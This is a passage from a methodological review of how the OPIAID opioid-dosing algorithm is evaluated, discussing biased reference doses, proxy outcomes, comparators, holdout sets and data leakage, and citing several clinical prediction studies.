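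OPIAID's preprint compares its causal models with two other methods. One adjusts the dose a patient received according to how the patient then felt, and the other uses the time the patient took to recover. Developers can learn something about past doses from both methods, but an anaesthetist could not use either as a simple alternative to the model.

### A rule that needs to know the outcome

Andersen and colleagues call the first method "clinician evaluated rule-based calculations". The calculation starts from the opioid dose that the patient received at the end of surgery and adjusts it by a standard amount that depends on the patient's response. In the preprint's one example, moderate pain during the first hour after surgery raises the dose by 2 mg of morphine equivalents. The rules also account for ORADEs and rescue doses. A patient who received 10 mg and woke with moderate pain, but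 had no ORADEs and needed no rescue doses, would have a calculated optimal dose of 12 mg.

This rule-based calculation cannot guide an anaesthetist's choice of dose, because it needs the patient's pain score after waking and the anaesthetist must choose the dose before then. Investigators can legitimately use it to label doses afterwards, but the preprint's plan also allows it to go forward to external validation as a candidate. They would then score it against a reference dose from the same rules, so its error would be zero for every patient and no other method could beat it. The journal protocol avoids this by sending only machine-learning models forward.

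In their protocol, Karlsen and colleagues plan to compare the algorithm's doses with the clinicians' doses by measuring how close each comes to the calculated optimal dose. The calculation starts from the clinician's dose, which gives the clinician an advantage. This is an inference from the published description of the rules, as are the consequences that follow, and the detailed rules may reduce some of them.

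Let D be the dose the clinician gave, a the adjustment and M the dose the model recommends. The reference dose is D + a, so the clinician's error is |a| and the model's error is |M − D − a|. When the adjustment is upwards, the model comes closer than the clinician only if M lies between D and D + 2a. Suppose the model recommends 15 mg for the patient who received 10 mg and woke in moderate pain. With a 2 mg adjustment, the model would have had to recommend between 10 and 14 mg to win, so it loses. The result depends heavily on the size of the adjustment:

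| Adjustment for moderate pain | Reference dose | Clinician's error (gave 10 mg) | Model's error (recommends 15 mg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mg | 12 mg | 2 mg | 3 mg |
| 3 mg | 13 mg | 3 mg | 2 mg |
| 5 mg | 15 mg | 5 mg | 0 mg |

Any adjustment above 2.5 mg reverses the ranking, even though the patient and the two doses are the same. Tran and colleagues' survey of Danish staff gives some idea of what clinicians think moderate pain requires. For a healthy 30-year-old with moderate pain half an hour after arrival in the PACU, the median rescue dose respondents would give was 0.09 mg/kg, or about 7 mg for the 80 kg patient described. For a frail 65-year-old of the same weight, it was 0.06 mg/kg, or about 5 mg. A rescue dose treats pain that has already set in, so it may overstate what the patient lacked earlier, and OPIAID's rules may add something for rescue doses on top of the 2 mg. Even so,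 2 mg looks small beside these doses, and a small adjustment keeps the reference dose close to whatever the clinician chose.

If the patient does well, the adjustment is presumably zero, so the clinician's error is zero by construction and the model can only tie by recommending exactly the same dose. But a patient who was comfortable after 20 mg might have done equally well on 12 mg, with less risk to breathing. A model that recommended 12 mg would then have an error of 8 mg even though its dose was better. Adjustments might also cancel out. If moderate pain adds 2 mg and vomiting subtracts 2 mg, the dose given to a patient who woke in pain and vomited would count as ideal.

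The combined effect can be large. If 60 of 100 patients do well and 40 have moderate pain that adds 2 mg to the reference dose, the clinicians' average error is 0.8 mg. To beat them, a model would need a smaller average error, which in practice means reproducing each anaesthetist's choice almost exactly. Other anaesthetists could not do that. In the survey, the middle half of the doses chosen for the same patient spanned at least 10.4 mg, so if the spread was roughly symmetrical, about half of the respondents were more than 5 mg from the median. A second competent anaesthetist who chose doses for these 100 patients independently would have a much larger average error than the first, and the result would be reversed if the second had been the one in theatre.

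A test that favours current practice also favours the wrong sort of model, even though it may seem prudent for safety because it makes a new model harder to approve. A model that imitates clinicians and adds small corrections will come closer to the reference dose than one that correctly gives a certain group of patients 5 mg more.

There is nevertheless a good case for using rules to set the reference dose. Anyone can read them, object to a particular step and recalculate the results with a different one. They produce the same dose for the same record every time, whereas a panel of experts would disagree and would need to read 656 sets of notes. Clinicians have evaluated the rules, and the investigators fix them before collecting the data, so nobody can choose a reference dose to make the algorithm look better. The rules also use information about how the patient responded, which neither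 the anaesthetist nor the model had. The small steps in dose are defensible because moderate pain after 10 mg is fair evidence that a somewhat larger dose would have been better, but weak evidence about what 20 mg would have done.

The rules are most reliable about whether a dose should have been higher or lower. For the patient who woke in pain after 10 mg, they establish with some confidence that the dose was too low, so the model's 15 mg is a change in the right direction. Investigators could count how often the model recommends more than the clinician gave to patients who then had pain, and less than the clinician gave to patients who then had ORADEs. Both counts are needed because a model that adds 5 mg for everybody would get a perfect score on the first. Investigators could also report patients with good outcomes separately, and repeat the whole comparison with adjustments of 2, 4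 and 6 mg to check whether the size of the adjustment determines if the clinicians or the model do better.

### Time to discharge readiness as a proxy for a good dose

OPIAID's other method uses a proxy outcome, an easily recorded measure that stands in for the outcome of interest. Here the proxy for how well the treatment worked overall is the time from a patient's arrival in the PACU until the patient meets the criteria for leaving. Andersen and colleagues prefer this to the actual length of stay because transport is often late. A patient who is ready after 60 minutes may wait another 40 for transport, a delay unrelated to the opioid. The group will also extract scores for how well patients move about on the ward up to the second day after surgery.

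Time to readiness is a plausible proxy because too little morphine can lengthen it through the wait for rescue opioid to work, and too much can lengthen it through drowsiness and slow breathing. For a group of similar patients, a graph of time against dose should therefore be U-shaped, with the best dose at the bottom. The preprint does not explain how the analysis derives a dose from a time, but finding the lowest point of that curve would be the obvious way. One patient's time is much less informative, because 90 minutes in the PACU could mean too much morphine or too little.

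Many things besides the opioid affect readiness for discharge. *Postanaesthesia care unit discharge criteria* gives the recommendations of the Danish Society of Anaesthesiology and Intensive Care Medicine, under which nurses score sedation, breathing rate, oxygen saturation, blood pressure, heart rate and other signs from 0 for normal to 3. The sedation and breathing scores are relevant to the dose because opioids affect both directly. But a patient scores 0 for oxygen only if saturation is at least 94% after ten minutes without extra oxygen, so someone with chronic lung disease whose saturation is normally 91% will score 1 after any dose of morphine. Low blood pressure may come from blood loss, and a fast heart rate from a fever.

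The type of surgery is a more serious problem because it affects both the dose and the recovery time. Suppose that after a small operation, patients recover in 50 minutes if they received 5 mg and in 40 minutes if they received 10 mg. After a large operation, the times are 120 and 100 minutes. The larger dose speeds recovery in both groups. Now suppose 80 of 100 patients who had the small operation received 5 mg, and 80 of 100 who had the large one received 10 mg. The average recovery time is then 64 minutes for all patients who received 5 mg and 88 minutes for all who received 10 mg, so pooling the operations makes the larger dose appear to delay recovery by 24 minutes.

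OPIAID's database includes the type of surgery, so its developers can compare patients who had similar operations, provided the categories are fine enough. Staffing is harder to adjust for. A nurse records a patient as "ready" after checking that the criteria are met. If nurses look after two patients each and check every 10 minutes, the recorded time is about 5 minutes late on average, but if they have five patients each and check every 30 minutes, it is about 15 minutes late. That 10-minute difference is as large as the whole benefit of the bigger dose after the small operation. Measuring readiness instead of length of stay removes the delay in transport but not the delay in checking.

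Slow checks probably do more than add noise, because both they and the dose depend on the hospital. *Variation in Intraoperative Opioid Administration by Patient, Clinician, and Hospital Contribution* analysed just over a million operations at 46 American hospitals and measured opioid use per kilogram of body weight and hour of surgery. After adjustment for patient characteristics, the hospital accounted for about 14% of the variation and the individual anaesthesiologist for another 12%. On average, the highest-dosing hospital gave five times as much as the lowest-dosing one. If a hospital with generous doses also has a crowded recovery unit, the model's estimate of morphine's effect will include delays that staffing caused. Developers can reduce this risk by comparing patients within the same hospital and at the same time of day, but few will have records of how many patients each nurse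 had at the time.

Mobility on the ward is even less directly related to the dose. A patient may stay in bed the next day because of a wound drain, a leg operation or the lack of a weekend physiotherapist, long after a single dose of morphine has worn off.

The group could check its proxies against a more direct measure. *The OPI•AID Zone Tool as a Composite Outcome* describes a chart that sorts patients into zones by their combined pain and adverse events. If patients who are ready early mostly fall into the low zones, within each type of operation and each hospital, time to readiness is a reasonable substitute where pain scores are missing. If they do not, choosing the dose with the shortest recovery would optimise patient flow through the unit. Managers may value that, but it is a different aim from relieving pain without harm.

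### Comparators that clinicians could use before giving the dose

To test whether the model is worth using in patient care, a benchmark must produce a dose or a prediction from the information clinicians have when they choose a dose. Several benchmarks can do this, and a model that outperforms one may still do worse than another.

| Comparator | Information needed | What a model shows by beating it |
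|---|---|---|
| The same dose for everyone | None about the patient | Patients' data contain some usable information |
| A dose per kilogram, reduced for older and sicker patients | Weight, age, general health | The other variables add something to the adjustments clinicians already make |
| Linear regression | The same data as the model | Curved relationships and combinations of variables matter |
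| The patient's last value, carried forward | An earlier measurement in the same patient | The model can anticipate change |
| The clinician's own dose or prediction | Whatever the clinician has noticed | The model improves on the judgment of the clinicians in the test |

**A fixed or weight-based dose.** A fixed dose is a weak comparison for an opioid model. In the Danish survey's four surgical cases, the median dose ranged from 0.12 to 0.38 mg/kg, or about 10 to 30 mg for an 80 kg patient, so giving everyone 20 mg would be far from usual practice at both ends. A dose per kilogram, reduced for age and illness, is a better test, and the survey suggests that it would reproduce much of what clinicians do. Respondents reduced the dose for age and illness but otherwise chose similar amounts per kilogram for men and women and for the two operations, knee ligament reconstruction and gallbladder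 removal. The rule would need a separate figure for each drug because respondents who used fentanyl chose the highest doses in morphine equivalents and those who used morphine chose the lowest.

Scoring a weight-based dosing rule against OPIAID's reference dose would be fairer than scoring the clinicians against it. The reference calculation uses neither the rule's dose nor the model's, so neither can have zero error simply because of how the reference is defined. The method that stays closer to clinicians' usual doses would still have some advantage.

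**Linear regression.** A linear regression gives each characteristic a fixed weight, so it cannot capture that age matters more in patients with kidney disease unless an analyst adds that interaction. More flexible methods can detect such patterns without this step, but that helps only if the patterns exist and there are enough data to find them. *Development and evaluation of machine learning-based prediction-modelling for initial vancomycin serum concentrations* (Grugel, Westhus and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison in which there were not enough data. Vancomycin is an antibiotic that fails if its concentration in the blood is too low and damages the kidneys if it is too high. The researchers studied 64 patients with sepsis in the intensive care unit of one German university hospital, all of whom had received a loading dose followed by a continuous infusion. The models predicted the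 first measured concentration, mainly from information available when the doctor chose the dose.

They tested three methods trained on these patients' data: elastic net, a linear regression that shrinks the weights of unhelpful variables towards zero, random forest and extreme gradient boosting. OPIAID also uses the last two. They compared these methods with seven published pharmacokinetic models that doctors already consult through a dosing tool. Repeated nested cross-validation kept the patients used for scoring apart from those used for training and tuning. Elastic net had the lowest average RMSE, a measure of error that gives extra weight to large misses, at 6.19 mg/L. Gradient boosting had 7.46, random forest 7.48 and the best pharmacokinetic model 7.83. Elastic net, the simplest of the three learning methods, beat the best pharmacokinetic model by 1.64 mg/L, while the other two beat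 it by only about 0.4 mg/L.

The comparison among the three learning methods is the fairer part of the study, because all three used the same patients and variables. Grugel and colleagues suggest that the relationships may really be linear and that heavy shrinkage suits a small sample. Even this ranking is uncertain, because each test portion contained only four or five patients and the errors varied widely between portions. The ranking also doesn't predict how the methods will compare in OPIAID, whose much larger database gives flexible methods a far better chance of finding real patterns. It does justify including a regression in the comparison, as OPIAID does.

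The comparison with the pharmacokinetic models is less even. The researchers trained elastic net on patients from the hospital where they tested it, whereas other groups had built the pharmacokinetic models on different kinds of patient, including people with obesity and recipients of stem cell transplants. Grugel and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a proper methodological benchmark. They took some care to be fair, for instance by filling in missing values of creatinine, a measure of kidney function, in the same way for both kinds of model. But body weight, which pharmacokinetic models commonly use, was missing for 14 of the 64 patients. A fairer test would first adjust each published model's average level to the local training patients, or would test all the methods at a second hospital.

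The study does not include the cohort's own average as a comparator. The measured concentrations had a standard deviation of 10.65 mg/L, so predicting the average of about 24 mg/L for every patient would give roughly that RMSE. Two of the seven pharmacokinetic models did worse, with RMSEs of 11.60 and 12.46 mg/L, so beating them shows very little. A developer who used only one of them as a baseline could have reported that machine learning halved the error. Elastic net cuts the error by about 40% compared with the simple average, which is a real achievement for a model built on 64 patients.

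A model with a lower average error can also do worse on the cases that matter most. The researchers sorted the concentrations into low (under 15 mg/L), on target and high (over 25 mg/L). The pharmacokinetic models correctly identified 70 to 100% of the low concentrations but only 13 to 65% of the high ones, while elastic net identified at least 64% in every category. High concentrations were common in this cohort, which helped elastic net's overall score. Elastic net also predicted a high concentration for about one in ten of the low results. A doctor who trusted that prediction would reduce the antibiotic dose for a patient with sepsis who was already receiving too little.

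More accurate prediction also doesn't establish that a model responds correctly to a change of dose. In the final elastic net, greater body weight slightly raised the predicted concentration, although heavier patients normally have lower concentrations after the same dose. Grugel and colleagues attribute this to doctors often giving heavier patients more of the drug. If the weight term includes some of the drug's effect, the model's estimate that each extra gram of the drug raises the concentration by 5.7 mg/L may also be wrong, and a doctor would need that estimate to choose a dose.

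For drugs given daily, the obvious prediction is that a patient's measurement tomorrow will be about the same as today's. Huang, Güiza and colleagues (2023) compared their models with this prediction in *Development and validation of the creatinine clearance predictor machine learning models*. Creatinine clearance measures how fast the kidneys remove waste from the blood, and doctors use it to set doses of drugs cleared by the kidneys, such as vancomycin. The group trained gradient boosting models on 2,825 intensive care patients from a nutrition trial and tested them on 9,576 others from the University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium.

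Over all days, the best model's predictions of the next day's clearance were off by 18.1 ml/min on average, only 12% less than the 20.6 ml/min error from assuming that clearance would stay the same as today's. RMSE fell more, from 40.1 to 28.9, which means that the model mainly reduced very large errors. The best model also used blood gas results and continuous monitoring of heart rate, blood pressure and breathing, but a version with only admission details and daily laboratory results did almost as well, with an RMSE of 29.0.

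Huang and colleagues then divided the days into stable ones, on which clearance changed by less than 20 ml/min, and unstable ones, which made up 31% of the total. The carried-forward value had the smaller average error on stable days (7.6 against 10.5 ml/min) but a much larger one on unstable days (50.1 against 35.5 ml/min). They conclude that the models capture changes in kidney function that current practice misses, and that the models' extra error on stable days is too small to affect treatment.

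The conclusion may be right, but splitting the days into stable and unstable determines much of the result in advance. The error of the carried-forward value is exactly the change from one day to the next, so calling a day stable when the change is under 20 ml/min selects the days on which this comparator does well. The unstable days are by definition those on which it misses by 20 ml/min or more. OPIAID's reference dose favours the clinician in a similar way when the patient does well. A doctor doesn't know which kind of day tomorrow will be, so the figures for all days measure the model's usefulness. A subgroup that doctors could recognise beforehand, such as patients whose clearance had already changed sharply since the previous day, would have been a more useful test. The study also didn't compare the model with a linear regression on the last few values, so it's unclear how much of the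 gain required gradient boosting.

A patient waking from an operation has no value from the previous day, but many patients have had an earlier operation, and OPIAID's rules could adjust the dose given then. If a patient received 10 mg last time and woke in moderate pain, the rules give 12 mg, and the anaesthetist could start from that figure, with some allowance for a different operation. OPIAID's database covers seven years, so it should contain many such patients. A causal model that could not improve on this adjusted dose would have little to offer them.

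**The clinician's own judgment.** Clinicians will want to know whether the model does better than they do, and some evidence suggests that this standard is not very high. In *Anaesthetist prediction of postoperative opioid use* (2023), Taylor, De Bruyne and colleagues asked specialist anaesthetists at eight Australian hospitals to predict, before anaesthesia, whether each patient would need opioids afterwards and how much. They compared 487 predictions with what the patients received. The anaesthetists expected 82% of patients to need opioids in the PACU, but 52% did. The median predicted dose there was 12 mg, expressed as oral morphine, and the median actual dose was 4 mg.

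By the study's counts, the anaesthetists correctly predicted for 60% of patients whether they would need opioids in the PACU. Predicting that every patient would need them would have been right for 52%. Expert judgment was therefore about nine percentage points more accurate than a rule that uses no information. The predicted doses also varied too little from patient to patient. On the line that Taylor and colleagues fitted to the data, the predicted dose rose only from about 10 mg for a patient who needed nothing to about 17 mg for one who needed 40 mg.

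The anaesthetists did better over the first 24 hours, when the rank correlation between predicted and actual doses was 0.53, than in the PACU, where it was 0.21. Squaring 0.53 gives about 0.28, not far below 0.313, the best R² among the models that Sunde and colleagues reviewed. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different patients and a rank correlation doesn't reflect the anaesthetists' tendency to guess too high. Still, it gives no reason to think existing models rank patients by need much better than an anaesthetist working from memory and a short conversation.

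These results are weaker evidence about how well anaesthetists choose doses. An anaesthetist who expects severe pain can give more opioid during the operation. If that works, the patient needs none in the PACU and the prediction counts as wrong, so part of the apparent overprediction may be successful prevention. The anaesthetists also made their predictions before surgery, which suited the study's original purpose of estimating the risk of nausea. OPIAID's dose comes at the end of surgery, when the anaesthetist has seen how the patient responded to the operation and to earlier opioids. A fair comparison would record both the anaesthetist's and the model's answers at that later point, for the same patient and the same dosing decision.

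The result would also depend on who took part, because the Danish survey found differences between professions and regions. An algorithm that recommends 3 mg less than usual could look better than current practice in one hospital and worse in another, even if it were equally accurate for individual patients in both. Investigators who use the clinician's dose as a comparator should therefore report results separately for each profession and hospital. They should also compare the algorithm with a weight-based dose, which stays the same across hospitals.

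## Dividing the data and keeping a retention set

A random forest can reproduce the outcomes of its training patients almost perfectly, including the part due to chance, which a dose-per-kilogram rule cannot do. Comparing the two on those patients would favour the forest regardless of how well it works on new patients. Developers therefore set some records aside before training starts. Andersen and colleagues use 80% of OPIAID's records for training, 15% as a test set and the last 5% as the retention set. Of 895,000 operations, that is 716,000, 134,250 and 44,750, before exclusions.

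Whether 5% is enough depends on how rare the outcome is. An event that occurs in 1% of cases would appear about 448 times in the retention set, enough to estimate its frequency to within about 9%. *Tutorial*, a 2024 guide to prediction research on blood clots in the veins, advises against validating a model on fewer than 100 events. OPIAID's retention set meets that standard for any event more common than about 1 in 450. If only half of the operations are eligible, the event would have to be more common than about 1 in 220, and some of the most dangerous opioid reactions may be rarer than that.

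### The order of the steps

The developers first decide which operations to include. OPIAID's external validation will include adults who have general anaesthesia, receive an opioid at the end of surgery and go to the PACU, and will exclude those whose spinal or nerve block already gives complete pain relief. Applying the same criteria to the old records would make the two sets of results comparable. The developers also need to consider which patients each exclusion removes. For example, excluding every operation without a pain score would remove patients who were too drowsy to answer the nurse, and these patients may have had too much morphine.

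Next, the developers randomly assign each patient, along with all of that patient's operations, to one of the three portions. The preprint gives the percentages but does not specify whether OPIAID's records are divided by patient or by operation.

The developers split the data before preprocessing it. They calculate values such as the median weight, which will replace missing weights, from the training portion alone and apply them unchanged to the other two portions. They train the candidate models, adjust settings such as the depth of a decision tree, and compare the results on the test set.

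The developers then freeze the model. They save the preprocessing values, the weights for pain and ORADEs, and the permitted dose range along with the trained model, because changing any of these can change a recommendation. They should also write down which scores they will calculate and what result would stop the project. A colleague outside the development team can keep the retention set until this is done. The developers then run the frozen model on it once and report the result. If they go back to improve the model after a disappointing result, the retention set becomes a second test set, and they will need new patients for an unbiased estimate.

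Under OPIAID's plan, the two best-performing methods go forward to external validation, but the preprint does not specify whether scores from the test set or the retention set decide which two. If the developers used the retention set to choose them, its scores would no longer be an unbiased estimate of how well the two methods perform.

### Why the test set stops being independent

Andersen and colleagues plan to open the retention set "after optimization in several iterations". Suppose that during those iterations the developers make 20 changes, none of which helps. Each change moves the ROC AUC on the test set up or down by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.002, and the developers keep a change only if the score rises. The average gain per change is then 0.0008, because rejected changes count as zero. After 20 changes the score has risen by about 0.016, although the model is no better.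 The model never trained on the test records, but information about them reached it through the developers' decisions.

*Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) expresses this as a formula in which each new model depends on the previous model and on that model's test result. The dependence makes a large difference to how much a test set can guarantee. If the developers fix all T models before testing any of them, the number of test records they need is

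n = ln(2T/δ) / (2ε²)

where ε is the largest acceptable error in a score such as accuracy and δ is the acceptable probability that any of the T scores misses by more than that. If each model depends on earlier results, the simplest safe method is to test every model on fresh records, which multiplies the total by T. With ε at one percentage point and δ at 5%, OPIAID's 134,250 test records would be enough for about 11 billion models fixed in advance, but for only five models developed one after another.

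These guarantees cover the worst case, and reusing test sets has done much less harm in practice. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) describes new test sets that researchers built for well-known image recognition tasks after other groups had spent years tuning models to the old ones. Scores on the new sets were generally lower, but the models that had done best on the old sets also did best on the new ones, and little or none of the drop came from reuse. The paper explains that successive models resemble each other and so make many of the same mistakes, which makes it less likely that one will score best by luck.

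The same reasoning applies to the choice among OPIAID's eight types of model. Suppose all eight have a true ROC AUC of 0.75, and each measured score has an independent standard error of 0.01. The best of the eight scores averages 1.42 standard errors above the true value, so the top-scoring model would score about 0.764. In practice the errors are correlated because all eight models are tested on the same patients, and an easy group of patients raises every score. If the correlation between any two errors is r, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − r). If r is 0.8, the top-scoring model would score about 0.756.

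A test set as large as OPIAID's would make the excess even smaller for common outcomes. By a standard approximation, an ROC AUC of 0.75 would have a standard error of only about 0.0015 for an outcome that affects 30% of patients. The standard error would reach 0.01 for an event that affects about 0.6% of patients, or about 800 in the test set. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured such effects across 2,047 datasets and found that the gain from picking a lucky random starting point for a model disappeared once datasets reached about 5,000 records. Results on OPIAID's retention set will therefore probably be similar to those on its test set for common outcomes such as moderate pain. A model is more likely to be chosen by luck where events are few, as with slow breathing or in a small group of frail patients.

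The retention set is also least precise there. For an event that occurs in 1% of cases, the same approximation gives a 95% margin of about ±0.026 for the ROC AUC measured on the retention set. That score would be unbiased, but it could not reliably distinguish a true AUC of 0.75 from an inflated 0.764.

### How information leaks between the portions

Data leakage occurs when a model has information during testing that it would not have about a new patient. Splitting the records correctly prevents some leaks, but others come from the variables.

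In *Learning pharmacokinetic dynamics with structured neural ODEs for precision dosing*, Maurel, Guilloux and colleagues (2026) used neural networks that learn how a drug's concentration changes over time. From three blood samples, their model estimated a kidney recipient's total exposure to tacrolimus between doses. They had 137 sets of measurements (profiles) from only 32 patients and tested the model on 46 random splits of the data. They state that they split the data by profile, not by patient, so almost every test profile came from a patient whose other visits were in the training data. The model's typical error was 7.99% in this test and 10.45% in a separate group of 72 patients.

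The leak may have contributed little to the increase. The error of the Bayesian method that clinicians already use rose almost as much, from 9.24% to 11.58%, so the second group was probably harder for any method, unless the Bayesian method's developers had also used some of the first group's patients. The first test is still useful for a transplant clinic, which sees the same patients for months and wants to know how well a model predicts their next visit. It is less relevant to an anaesthetist, who more often meets a patient for whom the model has no data from an earlier operation.

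In other datasets, this leak clearly raised the scores, though by very different amounts. *Limits of Predicting Colorectal Cancer PDX Engraftment* (2026) analysed 1,007 attempts to grow patients' tumours in laboratory animals, many of them repeats with the same tumour. The ROC AUC was 0.684 when the researchers split the attempts at random, but only 0.549, hardly better than chance, when they kept each patient's attempts on the same side of the split. *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* (2026) studied the detection of depression from short segments of brainwave recordings. Splitting by segment gave an ROC AUC of 0.9996, and splitting by person gave 0.939. The researchers also trained a model only to recognise individuals, then looked up the diagnosis of each person it identified. This method separated depressed from healthy people perfectly, so a model could achieve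 the nearly perfect score without learning anything about depression.

Having the same patients in the training and test data can also be harmless. In *Using Natural Language Processing to Identify Adverse Drug Events* (2026), 18 of 217 test notes came from patients who also had notes in the training data, and removing those notes left the scores of the nine models about the same or slightly higher. A diagnosis of depression is the same in every segment from one person, whereas one clinical note may describe a drug reaction and the next may not. Pain after surgery falls between these cases, because the same person may tolerate morphine badly twice but have a painful operation only once.

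If OPIAID splits the data by operation and a retention-set patient has had one other operation, there is an 80% chance that the other operation is in the training data. The developers could check whether this overlap affects the results by scoring returning and first-time patients separately, although returning patients may be easier to predict anyway. Splitting by patient prevents the overlap and has almost no drawback. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores* (2026), on models for appendicitis in children, recommends splitting this way and notes that published studies rarely report how they grouped repeated records.

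Splitting the data by patient does not help if the model uses variables recorded after the dose, because the retention set contains the same variables. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that 40.2% of published models for predicting events during a hospital stay used diagnostic codes, which hospitals finalise only after discharge. The models they trained on such codes predicted deaths in hospital very accurately, and the most important codes included brain death and an encounter for palliative care.

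Developers could easily make similar mistakes with OPIAID's database. It includes opioid use after surgery, complications and length of stay, all of which come after the dose. The timing of other fields is less obvious. For example, the code for the operation may describe what the surgeon expected to do or, if someone corrected it the next day, what the surgeon found. Developers therefore need to know when each value was entered, as well as the time it refers to.

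A leak of this kind usually shows up as an implausibly high score. In *A leakage-aware entropy screening protocol for structured biomarker panel evaluation* (2026), several ovarian cancer models had an ROC AUC of almost 1.0 with all available variables, but about 0.70 when restricted to a controlled set. For opioids, the best earlier model in the review by Sunde and colleagues had an R² of 0.313. If an OPIAID candidate reached 0.8 on a similar task, its developers should check for a leak before trusting the result. Removing the most influential variables one at a time is a quick way to find it.

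Grugel and colleagues guarded against this leak in their vancomycin study by setting a cut-off at the moment the doctor chose the dose. The model used laboratory values and vital signs only from before the cut-off, mostly averaged over the preceding 24 hours. The one exception was the vancomycin treatment, for which the model used the amount given up to the first blood test. That is reasonable for testing how well a model predicts a concentration, but a doctor choosing a dose can enter only the planned amount, which may differ from the amount given if an infusion stops early or runs late.

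**Preprocessing fitted on all the data.** Developers sometimes calculate a median or a scaling factor from the whole database before they split it. The effect is usually tiny, although textbooks warn against the practice. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) tested several leaks on eight prediction tasks and found that scaling and median imputation on all the data had almost no effect on average. In the tumour study, doing all the preprocessing on the full dataset added less than 0.01 to the ROC AUC. Maurel and colleagues disclose that in part of their work they calculated scaling constants from training and test patients together. One of those constants was the largest concentration, and in a rerun on 100 simulated datasets, leaving out the test patients did not change it in 82 of them.

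Preprocessing that uses the outcome is more dangerous. *Urinary extracellular vesicle microRNA profiles and prostate cancer biopsy outcome* (2026) compared two ways of choosing 50 molecular measurements as predictors. Choosing them using all patients, including those later used for testing, raised the ROC AUC from 0.726 to 0.768. OPIAID is much less prone to this error because it has far more patients and only a little over 50 variables. The error could still arise if the developers replaced each type of surgery with the average pain score of everyone who had it, since the average for a rare operation would include the test patients' own scores.

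Preprocessing leaks rarely produce a suspicious score. The only dependable way to detect one is to repeat the analysis with every step fitted on the training portion alone and compare the results.

### Dates, hospitals and resampling

A randomly chosen retention set contains patients from the same years and hospitals as the training data, which is why Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, object to calling such a set "independent". Developers can hold records back in several other ways or avoid a fixed split.

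| Method | What the score estimates | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Random retention set | Accuracy for similar patients in the same period | Gives no warning of change over time or between hospitals |
| Latest months held back | Accuracy after practice has moved on | The model cannot learn from the most recent care |
| One hospital held back | Accuracy at a hospital new to the model | The result depends on which hospital it is |
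| Cross-validation | Average accuracy of the method used to build the model | Repeats the training many times |
| Nested resampling | The same, allowing for the choice of settings | Multiplies the training again |
| Bootstrap | How much the score on the training patients flatters the method | Must repeat every step of development |

Holding back the latest 5% of OPIAID's seven years of data would reserve roughly the last four months of 2023. If anaesthetists had begun to use more nerve blocks by then, testing on this set would show a loss of accuracy that a random set would hide. Some patients in the set would also have had operations in the training period. The developers could keep these patients, since the model will also be used for returning patients, but should report results for first-time patients separately.

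Collins and colleagues advise against splitting by date during development, because developers then either train or test the model on older care. For data from several hospitals or regions, they prefer internal-external cross-validation, in which developers leave out one hospital or region, build the model on the rest, test it on the one left out, and repeat until each has been left out once. Their example is a model that predicts deterioration in patients with covid-19, which used data from 74,944 people in nine UK regions. The ROC AUC ranged only from 0.75 to 0.77 across the regions. Holding back a single region would have given one of those values without showing how much performance varied between regions. OPIAID could use the same method with its hospitals, where local dosing habits may matter more than regional differences did for the covid-19 model.

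Ordinary cross-validation divides the patients at random into, say, ten groups, and each group serves once as the test set for a model trained on the other nine. If the developers also use those scores to choose settings, the best score is biased upward in the same way as the score of the best of eight models. Nested resampling addresses this by running a second cross-validation inside each training portion to choose the settings, so the outer test patients don't influence the choice. Grugel and colleagues used 15 outer groups and repeated the procedure five times, giving 75 test results per method. With ten inner groups and 20 combinations of settings, such a scheme requires 15,000 training runs, which is easy with 64 patients but very slow with 716,000 operations.

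Both procedures test a method of building models. Developers usually then use the same method to build another model from all the patients' data, and that model goes into use, as Grugel and colleagues did. The retention set tests the frozen model itself.

#### The case against a single split

Many statisticians regard a single random split as a poor use of data. Collins and colleagues illustrate this with data from a trial of 20,207 trauma patients, of whom 3,089 died. They drew samples of different sizes, built a model on 70% of each sample and tested it on the other 30%, repeating this 500 times for each size. With small samples, the models were worse because they were trained on fewer patients, and the test scores varied widely because they were based on few patients. A sample of 200 leaves 60 patients for testing, of whom about nine would have died. OPIAID's percentages would not work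 for the vancomycin study, where a 5% retention set would contain three people.

Researchers who get a poor result can also split the data differently until they get a better one, and readers will see only the last attempt. *Developing clinical prediction models* (Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues, 2024) makes the same criticisms and recommends the bootstrap, which builds the model repeatedly on patients resampled from the original data.

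Both papers add that a split gains little in very large datasets, since overfitting is then small and the score on the training data is already close to the model's true performance. This is convincing for the logistic regression with 14 predictors that Collins and colleagues used, but much less so for some of OPIAID's candidate models. A k-nearest neighbour model that uses only the most similar patient will match each training patient to their own record and score perfectly on the training data, however large the database is. Such models must be tested on patients outside the training data, and in a very large dataset, holding some back does little harm. Collins and colleagues accept a split when a model is too complex for resampling, provided both portions are very large.

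The other reason to keep a retention set is that resampling can repeat only the steps that developers have programmed, so it cannot repeat their decision to redefine severe nausea after looking at the results. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes a related problem in an experiment where an analyst chose variables using a held-back set and then tested the final model on the same set. Neither cross-validation nor the bootstrap would have fixed the problem. The paper proposes a mechanism that limits what the analyst learns from each look at the held-back data, and notes that the only safe approach known before was to collect a fresh set every time. A retention set provides one fresh set without further data collection.

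Maurel and colleagues did this on a small scale. They chose one of their models after comparing variants on five simulated dosing schedules, so its good results there could have been partly luck. They then froze the design, specified the comparisons in advance, and tested the model on new simulated patients and five further schedules. With few blood samples per patient, its error was 10.9% on the original schedules and 8.2% on the new ones, compared with 14.4% and 29.2% for its main competitor. Luck in the selection therefore did not explain the model's advantage, at least within the simulation.

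They were less strict in an earlier part of the study, where they stopped training when error on the test patients was lowest, and they acknowledge that this favours their model. In one simulated scenario, the model had an average error of 15.0%, against 23.6% for the Bayesian comparator. In a separate analysis of ten datasets from that scenario, scored at the end of training, the comparator was more accurate, with an error of 14.6% against the model's 17.9%. The comparator's error changed too much between the two analyses for the stopping point to explain the whole reversal, but the first result is still hard to rely on.

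### Errors that every portion shares

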